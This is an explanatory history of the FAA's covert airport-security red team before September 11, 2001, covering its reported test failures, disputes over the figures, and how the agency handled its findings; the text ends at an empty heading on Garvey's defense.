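# The FAA's airport security red team and its unheeded warnings before September 11, 2001

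## Airport security before 2001 and the creation of the red team

From 1990 to 2001, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States, kept a small team of agents who posed as terrorists and tried to get mock bombs and weapons past airport security. It was formally named the Special Assessments Team, but most people called it the Red Team, a general term for a group that tests a defense by acting as an attacker. The team usually got through, and it reported this to its superiors for years. On September 11, 2001, hijackers passed the checkpoints at three airports, boarded four airliners and killed nearly 3,000 people. Former team members, FAA officials and federal investigators have disagreed ever since about why the warnings led to so little lasting improvement. Much of the disagreement is about who was responsible at the time for fixing the problems.

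### Who did what

Jane Garvey ran the FAA from August 1997 to August 2002. *Statement of Jane Garvey to the National Commission on Terrorist Attacks* (Garvey, 2003) describes how security duties were divided the day before the attacks. Airlines screened passengers and bags and were responsible for everything that went onto their planes. Airports secured their grounds and supplied local police. The FAA wrote the rules for 429 American airports and checked that airlines and airports followed them, but it did no screening. Congress had also told the FAA to promote the aviation industry. *Counterterrorism Evolves*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's 2004 final report, called this a "sometimes conflicting mandate."

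Most airlines hired contractors to run the checkpoints. According to the President's Commission on Aviation Security and Terrorism (1990), which investigated the bombing of Pan Am flight 103, they did so because several airlines shared each concourse and could split the cost of one security firm. One airline ended up contracting with 30 firms.

Kenneth Mead, Inspector General of the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, testified at the 9/11 Commission's *Hearing of the National Commission on Terrorist Attacks Upon the United States* (2003) that airlines typically gave screening work to the lowest bidder. He said screeners got perhaps 15 hours of training and usually earned the minimum wage, and at some airports turnover ran at about 400 percent a year. Mead had followed the subject since at least 1987, when he testified on it for the General Accounting Office (GAO), which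 audits agencies for Congress.

Airlines hired contractors to screen passengers, so when a screener missed a gun, the airline answered to the FAA. A rule giving the FAA direct authority over the screening companies had still not been issued on September 11. Responsibility also changed hands as a passenger walked through the airport. The airport operator was responsible for the fence, the terminal, and the concourse beyond the checkpoint, while the airline was responsible for the checkpoint and the aircraft. The 1990 commission counted as many as 25 organizations with security duties at a single airport and complained that this left nobody clearly accountable.

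The FAA oversaw airports and airlines day to day through local security field offices. Their inspectors ran routine compliance tests by carrying a standard, easily seen object through a checkpoint. If screeners missed it, the FAA could fine the airline. It could also send the airline a letter of correction, a formal notice to fix a violation, with no penalty attached.

### A defense built from past attacks

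The checkpoint was the oldest layer of airport security. Hijackers diverted many airliners to Cuba in the 1960s and early 1970s, and after two especially violent hijackings in 1972, metal detectors and X-ray machines became standard. They were effective against hijacking. By 1990 screeners had found some 42,000 firearms, and domestic hijackings never returned to their pre-1973 level, though the 1990 commission gave part of the credit to Cuba no longer being a safe harbor for hijackers.

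On December 7, 1987, a man whom Pacific Southwest Airlines had recently dismissed used his company identification to bypass the checkpoint, reportedly with a gun, and boarded flight 1771 from Los Angeles to San Francisco. He shot the crew, and all 43 people aboard died in the crash. The FAA then required employees to go through screening like everyone else, and proposed that airports install systems to control who could reach the aircraft. Airports and airlines objected to nearly every provision. The FAA estimated the cost at about $170 million, while airport groups estimated $1 billion. The agency made the rule final in January 1989, two weeks after the bombing of Pan Am flight 103.

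A bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, on December 21, 1988, killing 270 people in the air and on the ground. The bomb was in a radio-cassette player inside a checked suitcase. Months earlier, Pan Am had stopped matching transfer bags to passengers and had begun only X-raying them, although airport X-ray machines could not reliably detect plastic explosive. After the bombing, the FAA required airlines to match every bag to a passenger on international flights. Domestic flights still had no regular screening of checked bags in 1990.

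The FAA added two measures against bombs in domestic luggage only later in the decade: the CTX machine, which scanned checked bags for explosives, and CAPPS, a computer system that selected some passengers for extra security measures. From 1997, airlines had to run selected passengers' bags through a CTX machine, but only where the airport had a working machine and a qualified operator available.

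In theory, these layers backed one another up, so that a failure in one would not be fatal. But each addressed something that had already happened. Mead told the 9/11 Commission that this was a basic weakness of the model, and the FAA's own head of security had conceded in a speech in January 1990 that it was a "reactive agency". Garvey defended the approach by quoting Brian Jenkins of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, who held that security against terrorism is always reactive because anyone can think of more attacks than a system can guard against. An agency with a fixed budget does need a way to choose among imagined attacks. But that is also a fair argument for having a red team, since a test can show which attacks would succeed against current defenses. Jenkins sat on the 1997 White House commission that asked the FAA for more red-team testing.

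### The Pan Am 103 commission

President George H. W. Bush created the Pan Am commission, led by Ann McLaughlin, in August 1989. Its report of May 15, 1990, made more than 60 recommendations. One episode in the report shows why ordinary inspections had not been enough: an airline could comply with the rules and still be very vulnerable to attack. In October 1988, two months before the bombing, an FAA inspector looked at Pan Am's operation in Frankfurt and wrote that only hard work and "the tenuous threads of luck" were holding it together. The same inspector concluded that Pan Am was meeting the FAA's minimum requirements.

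The commissioners found the same gap at American checkpoints. For a compliance test of an X-ray machine, an inspector tied three sticks of imitation dynamite to a large clock with wires attached and put them in a bag or briefcase, with little effort to hide them. Nationwide, screeners found about 90 percent of test objects, up from about 80 percent in 1987. The FAA's standard for such obvious objects was 100 percent. The commissioners watched one of these imitation bombs go through a checkpoint unnoticed under a few sheets of paper.

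They also objected that screeners trained only on these crude objects, so a good detection rate showed how well they recognized the FAA's test kit but revealed little about whether they could find a carefully concealed bomb. The GAO had raised a related problem in *Proactive Management of FAA's Security Program Needed*, testimony dated December 18, 1989, the day Mead appeared before the commission. It reported that the FAA gave its inspectors no guidance on how much testing their inspections required.

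The commission therefore asked for realistic tests, with modern weapons and a serious effort to disguise them. It also wanted an outsider, such as the Inspector General, to monitor the testing of airport security.

It is slightly unclear how this led to a red team. *Statement of Bogdan Dzakovic to the National Commission on Terrorist Attacks* (2003) says that the team was created because the presidential commission had directed the FAA to improve its testing. Dzakovic was a leader on the team and became its best-known whistleblower. The team's charter traced it to commitments that Admiral James Busey, then the FAA administrator, made in testimony to the commission and to two bodies of the House of Representatives. Garvey also wrote of "discussions with that commission". The two accounts are compatible, but the charter's suggests that the team began as an administrator's promise, and later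 administrators could decide how fully to keep it.

*Recommendations of the President's Commission on Aviation Security and Terrorism*, a government table from about 1996, tracks what officials had done about each recommendation. One recommendation covered testing, baggage, access, X-ray equipment and passenger screening. For that recommendation, the table lists a baggage-matching rule and an access rule, but nothing on testing.

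Two other recommendations affected the conditions the team worked under. Before 1990, two layers of officials stood between the FAA's head of security and the administrator. The commission wanted a direct line, and the FAA created one in July 1990. The commission also wanted a federal security manager at each major airport with ultimate responsibility for security there, including the power to redirect an airline's security staff. The FAA appointed these managers at 19 of the largest airports, and the table marks the item complete, but the Inspector General later described them as on-site liaisons who monitored and coordinated. The airlines still did the screening, and the split the commission had wanted to end was largely intact.

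### The team and its charter

The fullest public description of the team is in a letter to the president from the Office of Special Counsel (2003), the independent federal agency that receives disclosures from government whistleblowers. The letter drew on the Inspector General's investigation. The team had about four to eight people at any time, while the FAA had several hundred other inspectors. Team members carried out covert tests at major airports in the United States and abroad, often traveling as ordinary passengers.

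The team belonged to a larger special assessment staff at the FAA's security division in Washington. Part of the staff's job was to use the weaknesses its testers reported to improve security measures and shape long-range policy. According to Dzakovic, the team's manager reported to the associate administrator for security, who reported to the administrator. Admiral Cathal Flynn was the associate administrator for most of the years in dispute.

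Under its charter, the "Concept of Operations", the red team was to "assess that aviation security requirements are applied and effective under actual operating conditions". A field office could check whether an airline applied a requirement, but testing whether the requirement was effective took someone who behaved like an attacker. The red team hid its mock bombs in cluttered bags, while field inspectors put theirs in uncluttered ones, following standard procedures that the FAA had designed partly to be fair to the airlines, since a miss could cost them money.

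Over the years it ran four main kinds of test:

- whether an airline noticed that a passenger had not boarded, and took that passenger's bag off the plane
- whether screeners spotted opaque objects in checked bags
- whether checkpoints caught what they should, by X-ray, metal detector or hand wand
- whether CTX machines and their operators found mock explosives

Garvey told the 9/11 Commission that the FAA had designed the team to inform strategic decisions by its most senior security officials. Its results were not meant to be the basis for local enforcement, though inspectors sometimes used them that way. This design was defensible, because airlines would have contested every fine based on an ingenious disguise, and penalty cases would have left the team less time to look for new weaknesses. But it also meant that the team, which had the most realistic picture of checkpoint security, could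 not penalize the airlines that ran the checkpoints.

Leo Boivin, the team's manager, drafted its charter in 1994, four years after the team began. The Inspector General found no other document that described the team's mission and work. The charter called for unannounced tests but did not specify what kinds of test the team should run, how it should choose airports or what its reports should contain. FAA managers did not consider it the team's job to return and check whether reported weaknesses had been fixed, and they left these follow-up tests to the field offices.

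Dzakovic joined the team in 1995, after eight years at the FAA, including work as a federal air marshal. He and Steve Elson, another former member, later went to the Inspector General's office to complain about how the FAA was treating the team's results.

### Calls for more testing, 1996 and 1997

On July 17, 1996, TWA flight 800 crashed into the Atlantic near New York. Many people wrongly assumed that a bomb had caused the crash, as FlightGlobal later noted, and their fear prompted Congress and the White House to act. In the FAA's reauthorization act of that year, Congress ordered the administrator to conduct "periodic and unannounced inspections" of airport and airline security systems to determine how effective and how vulnerable they were. The passage Dzakovic quoted from the act does not mention a red team, but the inspections it required closely match the team's work. The act made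 a legal duty of what had begun as Busey's promise.

The White House commission led by Vice President Al Gore told the FAA to increase red-team testing and make it a regular part of each airport's security plans. It wanted "frequent, sophisticated attempts" to dodge security measures, to find weaknesses and anticipate what a capable enemy might try.

The White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security's *Final Report to President Clinton* (1997) also urged regulators to form partnerships with industry and replace confrontation with cooperation, reserving their full powers for companies that refused. Covert tests that airlines would probably fail did not fit easily with this approach. The testing passages that Dzakovic quoted from the act and the commission directed the FAA to look for weaknesses but did not say what it had to do once it found them.

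The FAA took up some of the advice. In the late 1990s, according to Garvey, it adopted several of the red team's methods for its ordinary inspectors, under the name "Realistic Operational Testing". The red team stayed small. After September 11 the FAA grounded the team's agents, and the government disbanded the team as it moved aviation security to the new Transportation Security Administration.

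## What the red team found, and why official figures looked better

FAA field offices and the red team tested many of the same defenses, but former team members said the two got nearly opposite results. Where a field office found that screeners caught about 90 percent of test objects, the red team might find about 10 percent. Most of the gap is probably due to the red team's tests being harder. The gap's size is hard to establish because the FAA kept its detection rates secret from 1997 and many of the red team's best-known numbers rest on one man's testimony.

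### Two ways to test a checkpoint

In a compliance test, field inspectors kept the bag uncluttered and turned the mock bomb so that the X-ray operator had a clear view of it. In a report on its investigation of the red team, the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2002) explained that these tests had to be easy because a fine was legally enforceable only if the inspector had followed standard criteria that the airlines' screening contractors knew. Red team agents followed no such criteria, so the FAA considered their results unsuitable for penalty cases, and airlines risked fines only on the kind of test their screeners could prepare for.

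Steve Elson, the former red team member, ridiculed the standard dynamite-and-clock device in CBS News' *How Secure Are Our Airports?*, a *60 Minutes* report broadcast within days of September 11. He said he had written to FAA headquarters to ask whether terrorists had signed an agreement to use a big, obvious bomb. He obtained a replica of a more sophisticated device and tried it 50 to 60 times. Screeners detected it once, and he talked his way out of it.

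Elson claimed that the FAA often told airports and airlines when a compliance test was coming, but the GAO described the same tests as unannounced. Some local offices may have given warnings that headquarters did not intend. Even without a warning, a screener who had trained on the test kit knew what to look for.

Field inspectors sometimes used a harder test. According to GAO's *Aviation Security* (June 2000), a report on screeners, they carried "improvised explosive devices", simulated bombs built from modular, off-the-shelf parts. The FAA regarded these as a training tool and never fined an airline for missing one, while missing a standard test object could bring a fine of up to $11,000. The FAA's field results therefore mixed easy and hard tests, which later distorted its national statistics.

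Even a 90 percent detection rate on compliance tests meant that screeners missed one obvious object in ten, and the 1990 commission had already warned that such scores revealed little about their ability to find concealed bombs. GAO's *Aviation Security*, issued after the attacks, reported that screeners' performance fell significantly as tests came closer to what a terrorist might do, but it gave no figures.

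### The red team's results and where the numbers come from

The Inspector General's staff reviewed the red team's records and concluded that the team had reported high failure rates throughout its existence. But they left sensitive data out of their report, and the official documents give counts for only one series of tests, at Frankfurt. Nearly all the other numbers come from Dzakovic's public statements.

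| What the team tested | Place and date | Reported result | Source of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray screening of checked bags | Frankfurt, 1996 | 0 of 31 mock bombs detected | FAA letter described by the Office of Special Counsel; Dzakovic gives the same total |
| Checkpoints | Many US airports, 1997 and 1998 | About 10% detected; about 3% at one airport | Dzakovic |
| Checkpoints, with firearms | Nationwide, no date given | More than two thirds missed | Dzakovic |
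| Access to secure areas | One major US airport, 1998 | About 85% of attempts succeeded | Dzakovic |
| CTX machines | US airports, about 1998 to 2001 | Poor detection, no rate given | Dzakovic |
| Airport with the latest bomb detection equipment | A second European airport, 2000–01 | As bad as at the first, no rate given | Dzakovic |

Figures that only Dzakovic reported may still be accurate. He led some of these tests himself, and his numbers match the official count at Frankfurt, the only place where the two can be compared. But he gave most results as rounded percentages without the number of tests, so nobody can work out how much chance might have affected them.

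### Frankfurt, 1996

The Frankfurt tests covered bags that American airlines X-rayed before loading. The red team planned 60 tests, each with a simulated explosive device in a suitcase. Screeners missed the device in all of the first 13. The FAA then suspended testing to give the airlines a chance to improve. When the team resumed a few months later, screeners missed all 18 of the next devices, and Admiral Flynn, the FAA's head of security, ended the project. He described all this in a letter to the German authorities dated May 21, 1996. Dzakovic's testimony did not name the airport, but his account of 31 successes in 31 attempts at a major European airport that year plainly refers to the same tests.

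Thirty-one tests may sound like too few to conclude much, but a run of nothing but failures is quite informative. Suppose screeners had the same chance *p* of detecting each device, and that the tests were independent of one another. The chance of 31 misses in a row is then (1 − *p*)^31. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/31) ≈ 0.09

Screeners missed the device in all 31 tests, which puts the 95 percent upper bound on their detection rate at about 9 percent. If they had been catching more than that, a run of 31 misses would have happened less than one time in 20, and at a detection rate of 20 percent, about one time in 1,000. Running all 60 planned tests without a detection would have lowered the bound only to about 5 percent, so stopping early lost little information about how bad the screening was at that point.

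The calculation assumes the system was the same in both rounds, although the pause was meant to let the airlines change it. The 18 misses after the pause alone give an upper bound of about 15 percent on the detection rate, so the airlines could have improved detection slightly but not fixed it. The calculation also assumes that the tests were independent, which is doubtful. If the team reused a few suitcases whose contents hid the device well, those tests would tend to fail together, and the 31 tests would provide less information than 31 independent ones.

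The results also do not provide an estimate for other airports. They cover one screening method used by American carriers at one foreign airport, which the FAA did not choose at random. The Inspector General's office told the Special Counsel that FAA managers had expected poor results and had ordered the tests to help persuade Congress to pay for better explosives detection equipment. Testing abroad also required the host government's approval, which a number of countries refused, so even the team's combined foreign results would be a skewed sample.

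The Inspector General's office and Dzakovic also disagreed about what had failed. The office blamed the X-ray machines of the time, whose poor black-and-white images made it hard to pick out objects in a cluttered suitcase, while Dzakovic blamed inattentive operators. The number of misses cannot settle the dispute, since either problem could cause them. The FAA tried to address both to some extent, by retraining screeners and seeking new machines.

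### Checkpoints and firearms

The checkpoint tests of 1997 and 1998 are the most direct comparison between the two methods. According to the Office of Special Counsel, the FAA's security operations staff requested them to help determine whether the field offices' results were valid. The official documents confirm that the tests took place and explain why, but do not give the detection rates.

Dzakovic told the 9/11 Commission that the red team's results were "basically" the inverse of the field offices'. In an earlier statement in *The Paul Revere Forum*, he said the team got guns and bombs through at least 85 percent of the time in most cases, and 97 percent of the time at one airport. The two accounts are reasonably consistent, since a 97 percent success rate for the team means a 3 percent detection rate for the screeners, and "at least 85 percent" is compatible with detection rates around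 10 percent. His summary at the start of the 2003 testimony, that the team breached security "up to 90%" of the time, is less precise and does not quite fit the 97 percent figure.

Elson gave CBS News the same account, in which official success rates of 90 or 95 percent became failure rates of 90 or 95 percent. This is only weak corroboration, because the two men had compared notes and campaigned together for years.

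Better support comes from a comparison reported by the GAO. In 1998 the FAA and one foreign government jointly tested screeners at one or more airports in each country, using the same objects and procedures. The GAO could not publish the results or name the country, which was one of five it had visited (Belgium, Canada, France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom), but it disclosed that the foreign screeners' detection rate was more than twice the American rate. Since no detection rate can exceed 100 percent, American screeners must have found fewer than half of the objects. That is well below the 80 percent they found in the FAA's 1987 compliance tests, but it does not confirm a rate as low as Dzakovic's 10 percent.

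If American screeners missed more than half of the objects in the joint test while foreign screeners found over twice as many, the tests cannot simply have been too hard for anyone to pass. The main reason to discount red team results is that a real attacker might be less skilled than the agents, who knew the equipment, the procedures and the habits of screeners, and could practice the same trick at airport after airport. The team's success rate could therefore overstate the chance that a given attack would get through. But a group planning an attack could choose its airport and method, which the average over all checkpoints does not take into account.

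The same gap appeared years later, after federal employees had replaced the airlines' contractors. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the GAO found that in covert tests at the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) up to October 2015, screeners did much better when the agency's local field officers ran the tests than when outside contractors did. Fortune (2015) reported that in another set of tests, Homeland Security red teams posing as passengers got through in 67 of 70 attempts. Since the government now ran both the screening and the field tests, fairness to airlines can hardly explain why local testing still gave better results.

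The evidence on firearms is weaker. Dzakovic testified that more than two thirds of the guns in a national red team study got past security, and that the FAA then stopped testing with guns. He gave no date or number of tests. The Inspector General's staff examined the team's statistics and found no pattern of dropping a type of test because of poor results.

Screeners found nearly 23,000 guns between 1990 and 1999, according to the GAO, with the yearly total falling from 2,853 to 1,570. These figures don't give a detection rate because they leave out the guns that screeners missed. The decline could mean that fewer passengers were carrying guns or that screeners were missing more of them. Each year, some misses came to light by accident when screeners at a connecting airport found loaded guns on passengers who had already cleared a checkpoint at their first airport.

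### Getting into secure areas

Access control is meant to keep unauthorized people from bypassing checkpoints and reaching aircraft, ramps and baggage rooms. It relies mainly on locked doors, identification badges and employees who challenge strangers. FAA inspectors had a history of overrating these controls. GAO's *Security at Airports* (1988) found that inspectors judged the control of badges and vehicle permits mainly by asking airport or airline officials how the system worked, which produced inaccurate assessments.

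Dzakovic said that in 1998 he led tests at a major American airport whose computer-controlled access system had cost millions of dollars, and that the team got past it about 85 percent of the time. The Inspector General's breakdown of the team's special projects lists "limited access control testing" in 1994, 1995 and 1997, but not in 1998. Either Dzakovic misremembered the year or the breakdown was incomplete.

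The Inspector General's staff ran similar tests soon afterwards and, unusually, published the counts. Stefani (2000), in *Aviation Security*, reported that between December 1998 and April 1999 they tried to enter secure areas 173 times at eight major airports and succeeded 117 times, or 68 percent. They also boarded aircraft 117 times, but the match is a coincidence, because some entries led to no boarding and others to several. The planes belonged to 35 carriers, and 18 of the planes had passengers on board. On 12 occasions, the testers were seated and ready for departure when they ended the test.

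Most of these boardings required little ingenuity. Testers followed employees who had not made sure doors closed behind them, or walked through cargo facilities without being stopped. *Airport Access Control* (1999), a report by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, blamed airports, airlines, individual employees and the FAA, whose policies it said contributed to the weaknesses.

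The FAA responded with about 3,000 tests at 79 airports in the spring of 1999 and announced that its results were "strikingly" different. In 96 percent of its tests, no tester stayed aboard an aircraft for three minutes or more without being challenged. The Inspector General's tests had set no minimum time aboard. The 96 percent also included some tests, such as driving through a vehicle gate, that could not have ended on an aircraft. Stefani's office found that the FAA's testers had got into secure areas 56 percent of the time.

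Stefani called this very similar to her office's 68 percent. The 12-point difference is not trivial, but it could easily come from comparing eight major airports with a much larger group. At either rate, testers got in more often than not, and the FAA's claim of dramatic improvement relied on a different measure.

Access control then improved, at least while the FAA was pressing airports about it. In December 1999 and January 2000, FAA agents entered secure areas unchallenged in 40 percent of attempts at 10 airports. In February and March 2000, the figure was 31 percent at 83 airports, where agents boarded 82 aircraft. The two groups of airports were different, so the drop does not reliably measure progress. But at one airport that kept failing, the FAA demanded a fix, guards appeared at the doors, and access came under control. This is the clearest case in the published results of a test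 leading to a fix that worked.

CBS News reported that GAO investigators with fake identification also got past the checkpoints at two major airports on every attempt in 2000.

### CTX machines

Dzakovic said the team's results in the CTX tests were poor until August 1999, when its manager told agents to notify FAA staff at an airport before they came. He did not give the usual detection rate, but he said that detection was 100 percent on his next two trips, when he gave notice, and that results fell back to their usual level when he stopped. The Inspector General analyzed all the team's CTX trips and found slightly higher failure rates after the instruction than before it. Dzakovic's two trips are too few to outweigh that finding, but agents followed the instruction inconsistently, which makes the before-and-after comparison less reliable.

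A failed CTX test was also ambiguous, because the machine could have missed the explosive or the operator could have dismissed its alarm. The Los Angeles Times' *Bag Scanning System Called Easily Foiled*, which reported on Dzakovic's charges, said that it was unclear whether the machines, the operators or the interaction between them had failed, and that the machines' actual detection rate was classified.

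Other tests suggest that operators were a large part of the problem. Stefani reported that a significant number of operators failed recent FAA tests, mostly because they cleared the test bag without a search after the machine sounded an alarm. They got little practice because more than half of the installed machines screened fewer than 225 bags a day, although the FAA had certified them to screen 225 an hour. Use was low partly because CAPPS selected fewer passengers than the FAA had expected.

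The machines may also have been at fault. James O'Bryon, a Pentagon official who had overseen FAA tests of the equipment, told Congress in October 2001 that the required detection and false-alarm rates reflected the limits of existing equipment. If regulators had tightened them by a couple of percentage points, he said, few if any machines would have passed. Because a red team test covered the machine and its operator together, it was a good way to find out whether a bomb would reach the aircraft, but it gave little indication of what needed fixing.

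### The "446 of 450" figure

The Village Voice reported that by 1998 the red team had breached security at San Francisco's airport in 446 of 450 attempts, a failure rate of 99.11 percent for the airport. This is the most dramatic figure associated with the red team, but it probably did not come from the team.

The CBS News report of September 2001 had given the same numbers a different origin. In it, Elson described an FAA memo about an outside firm that Admiral Flynn had hired in 1998 to assess one major American airport, which CBS News had agreed not to name. The firm ran 450 tests and was caught four times. CBS News presented the tests as evidence that the red team was not alone in getting such results. Both outlets mentioned testers with a gun behind a belt buckle and a MAC-10 machine gun on their backs, so they were very likely describing the same tests, although the Village Voice attributed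 those details to an internal airline memo.

Contractors were assessing airports that year. In FAA's *Aviation Security Advisory Committee Meeting* (1998), a transcript from April, FAA official Rick Lazarick described a program that assessed vulnerabilities at airports that had volunteered. He named Denver, Detroit, Orlando and Newark. He said the contractors mostly relied on interviews and observation and sometimes ran small-scale tests, which does not sound like 450 attempts at one airport. He also mentioned assessments outside his program, and the memo may concern one of those.

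The figure of 446 out of 450 is unconfirmed. The best available account traces it to a contractor at an unnamed airport, which conflicts with its attribution to the red team and to San Francisco. Even if the count is right, it combines attempts on baggage areas, passenger lounges, catering carts and checkpoints, so it is not a detection rate for screeners.

### How a pooled rate rose while screeners got worse

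The FAA's national figures had another problem, unrelated to the red team. Under the Government Performance and Results Act, which requires federal agencies to set goals and measure progress toward them, the FAA had set a goal for detecting dangerous objects in carry-on bags. It reported that it had almost met this goal for fiscal year 1999.

The GAO's June 2000 report showed that the apparent progress came from a change in the mix of tests. The FAA had calculated a single detection rate from field tests with standard objects and field tests with improvised explosive devices, which were harder to detect. In 1999 its inspectors ran a larger share of the easier tests than in 1998, so the combined rate rose even though the detection rate fell for both types of object.

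The actual rates were secret, but invented ones show how this works. Suppose screeners find 80 percent of standard objects and 20 percent of explosive devices, and that neither rate changes. If inspectors divide their tests equally between the two, the pooled detection rate is

0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% = 50%

If the next year they use standard objects in 80 percent of tests, it becomes

0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68%

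The rate has risen by 18 points without any screener improving. It could rise even if screeners got worse. If the two detection rates slip to 78 and 18 percent in the second year, the pooled rate is still 66 percent. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, and they usually address it by reporting each group separately or holding the mix constant.

FAA officials told the GAO that agents in the field chose which test objects to use. The officials had not known that agents would use explosive devices less often, and had not considered how this would affect the result. Their account is believable, since agents could have drifted toward the easier objects for ordinary reasons, and the GAO did not accuse anyone of arranging it. The FAA also acknowledged that it fell far short of its other goal, for objects carried on the body through metal detectors, an admission that an agency intent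 on hiding bad news might have tried harder to avoid.

The FAA's response to the criticism is harder to defend. The GAO recommended separate goals for the two kinds of object. FAA officials agreed with the intent, but said that combining the results was reasonable because the Department of Transportation tried to limit the number of goals it reported under the act. They expected to revise the goals because training and monitoring systems they had counted on were late, but they did not plan to change the calculation. The GAO answered that a measure had to be meaningful, and that this one could show improvement where none existed. By then the FAA could no longer say that it was unaware of the problem, which it could have fixed by adding one line to a performance report.

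### Detection rates the public could not see

The government had once published its checkpoint results. In 1978, screeners missed 13 percent of the objects in FAA tests, a rate that both the agency and the airlines considered "significant and alarming." In 1987 they missed 20 percent, which the FAA called unsatisfactory. These were compliance tests, so even the published figures overstated how well screeners performed. But anyone could see from them that performance had worsened over nine years, and Congress could ask about them.

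From 1997 the FAA treated its test results as sensitive security information, which barred their public release without making them classified. The GAO continued to examine the results but put its findings on detection rates since 1990 in a separate report with limited distribution. The report's title, *Screeners Continue to Have Difficulty Detecting Dangerous Objects*, revealed its general conclusion. In public, the GAO could describe the results but not give the detection rates. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2000), testimony to a Senate subcommittee that April, said that screeners' ability to detect test objects was not improving and in some cases was getting worse. The auditors also knew of two simulated bombs that had made it through checkpoints and onto aircraft during tests.

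There is a reasonable case for this secrecy, because detection rates by airport or by type of weapon would help an attacker decide where to go and what to carry. A national average would help much less, and the FAA had published one before. Secrecy also made the pooled measure harder to challenge. The FAA could publicly report that it had almost met its goal, while the two falling detection rates that contradicted this impression stayed in a document most readers were not allowed to see.

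## What the FAA did with a finding

FAA headquarters had the nonpublic detection rates. The red team sent it written reports, and the agency's own assessments had also found shortcomings in checkpoint screening, according to staff testimony at the 9/11 Commission's *Public Hearing* (2004). Headquarters officials acted on at least some of the reports but had no reliable way to find out whether their actions had worked.

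### From the written report to the checkpoint

The reports went to the Office of Civil Aviation Security, the FAA division that Admiral Flynn ran from 1993 to 2000. Officials there could use a finding to change national policy, for example on how airlines matched bags to passengers. They could also fine the airline that had failed the test or send it a letter of correction. Mead told the 9/11 Commission that the FAA passed the team's results to screening companies as well as airlines. But the companies worked for the airlines, so it was largely up to each airline to make its contractor improve.

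Although the FAA considered red team results unsuitable for penalty cases, the Inspector General listed fines among the agency's responses to the team's findings, without saying how many there were. Most of the fines probably came from local inspectors, who according to Garvey sometimes followed up on problems the team had found. The inspectors could then run a standard test of their own.

The Office of Special Counsel's letter to the president describes what the Inspector General called "programmatic weaknesses" in this process. For example, the FAA had no standard procedures for using the team's reports to improve security, so what happened to a report depended a good deal on who read it.

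Headquarters also did not track whether airlines fixed the problems. An official who sent an airline a letter of correction had no routine way of learning six months later whether the same checkpoint was still failing to detect mock bombs.

The field offices were in a better position to find out, and the FAA had made them responsible for following up on the team's findings. But headquarters did not routinely send them copies of its letters of correction, so an inspector could visit a checkpoint every week without knowing that it had told the airline to fix the problems there. The Inspector General's own account varies slightly on this point. Mead (2003) wrote in *Statement Before the National Commission on Terrorist Attacks Upon the United States* that the FAA did share the team's results with its field staff. Both may be right, since an office could learn that a checkpoint had failed without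 learning what headquarters had asked the airline to do.

The red team usually heard nothing back either, which Mead said frustrated its members. Agents who did not know how an airline planned to fix a weakness also could not warn headquarters if the fix would be easy to get around.

The most important weakness was probably in follow-up testing, which FAA managers left to the field offices. (The Inspector General's sources for this were Flynn; Boivin, the team's manager; and the charter Boivin had written.) The red team found weaknesses with hard tests, but the field offices mostly checked the corrections with easy ones, which could not show whether screeners had learned to find a hidden bomb. Field inspectors adopted more realistic methods in the late 1990s, which may have narrowed this gap. Even so, the Inspector General found no effective system for ensuring that field offices acted on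 the team's findings or that their corrections worked.

The team sometimes returned to an airport. Dzakovic said it did so to run different kinds of tests, never to check whether anyone had fixed the earlier problem. However, the Inspector General's staff found a handwritten note in a mission folder about one return trip planned specifically as a follow-up. They did not look into the purpose of the other return trips because they had concluded that follow-up was not the team's job, so they may have missed other exceptions.

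The Inspector General claimed that screening companies would have performed consistently better if headquarters had coordinated and tracked repairs. This probably overstates the benefit, since airlines would still have given the work to the lowest bidder and many screeners would still have been new to the job. But with tracking, the FAA would at least have known which of its letters were having no effect.

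### Frankfurt

After the 1996 tests in Frankfurt, in which X-ray screeners missed every mock bomb, the FAA did nothing to fix the problem and never sent the team back to retest, according to Dzakovic. The Inspector General's office gave the Special Counsel a different account. It said that Robert Blunk, who managed FAA security for Europe, Africa and the Middle East, worked with his inspectors to train the airlines' screeners, using still X-ray images of all the bags that had contained the mock bombs. Blunk also met with the most senior official in the German transport ministry to argue for several layers of security instead of a single check. The FAA showed the Germans its test results, and they agreed to develop such a system.

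Dzakovic was therefore wrong that nothing had happened, but it was an understandable mistake, because nobody had told the team about any of this.

It is unclear how much the training helped. The images would have shown screeners what a hidden device looked like on an X-ray, which was more useful than practicing on the standard test kit. But screeners could have learned to recognize those particular bags and still missed a bomb in a different one. Training also could not sharpen the machines' poor images. The only evidence of a lasting result that the Inspector General's office offered was Germany's reputation for highly refined security by 2003.

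The second round of the Frankfurt project was its one proper follow-up test, and it showed that whatever the airlines had done during the pause was not enough. The training and the meetings with German officials were a more serious response, but according to Dzakovic, the team never returned for a third round.

FAA managers may have seen little need for a follow-up test. They could already use the failures to ask Congress for better detection equipment, which the government later bought and installed. This was a substantial response to the finding, but without a follow-up test the FAA did not know whether screeners in Frankfurt could now find a bomb.

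### San Juan

In April 1998 the team was testing baggage matching at the airport in San Juan, Puerto Rico. A power failure had knocked out one airline's automated matching system, and the airline said it was matching bags by hand instead. Agent Carrie Hancasky identified herself to the airline's station manager, as the charter required when the team came across a serious security problem. The team then suspended testing until the system was working again. The Inspector General's office later defended this decision, saying that the airport now knew about the testers and that any further results would have been in doubt.

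Dzakovic and Boivin later disagreed about what the team's written report had left out, but what happened to the finding is fairly clear. The team questioned in its report whether Hancasky's checked bag had ever left Miami, where the trip had started. The FAA notified its field unit in San Juan, whose agents investigated and found that it had not. The FAA nonetheless sent the airline a letter of correction for not following the proper procedures for matching bags by hand.

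This case comes closer than the other to how the system should have worked. The finding reached the right local office, whose agents answered a question that the team could not, and the airline got a formal notice. Still, the Inspector General's account mentions no later test of whether the airline could match bags by hand during another power failure.

The letter may also have missed part of the problem. Dzakovic told the 9/11 Commission about an unnamed airport, apparently San Juan, where the team happened to test while cruise ships were loading and unloading passengers. He said security "simply broke down" in the crowds. If he was right, the airline needed more staff or a plan for busy days, and reminding it of the correct procedure would not have helped much. Testing again during a cruise ship rush would have been a good way to find out.

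### Garvey's defense

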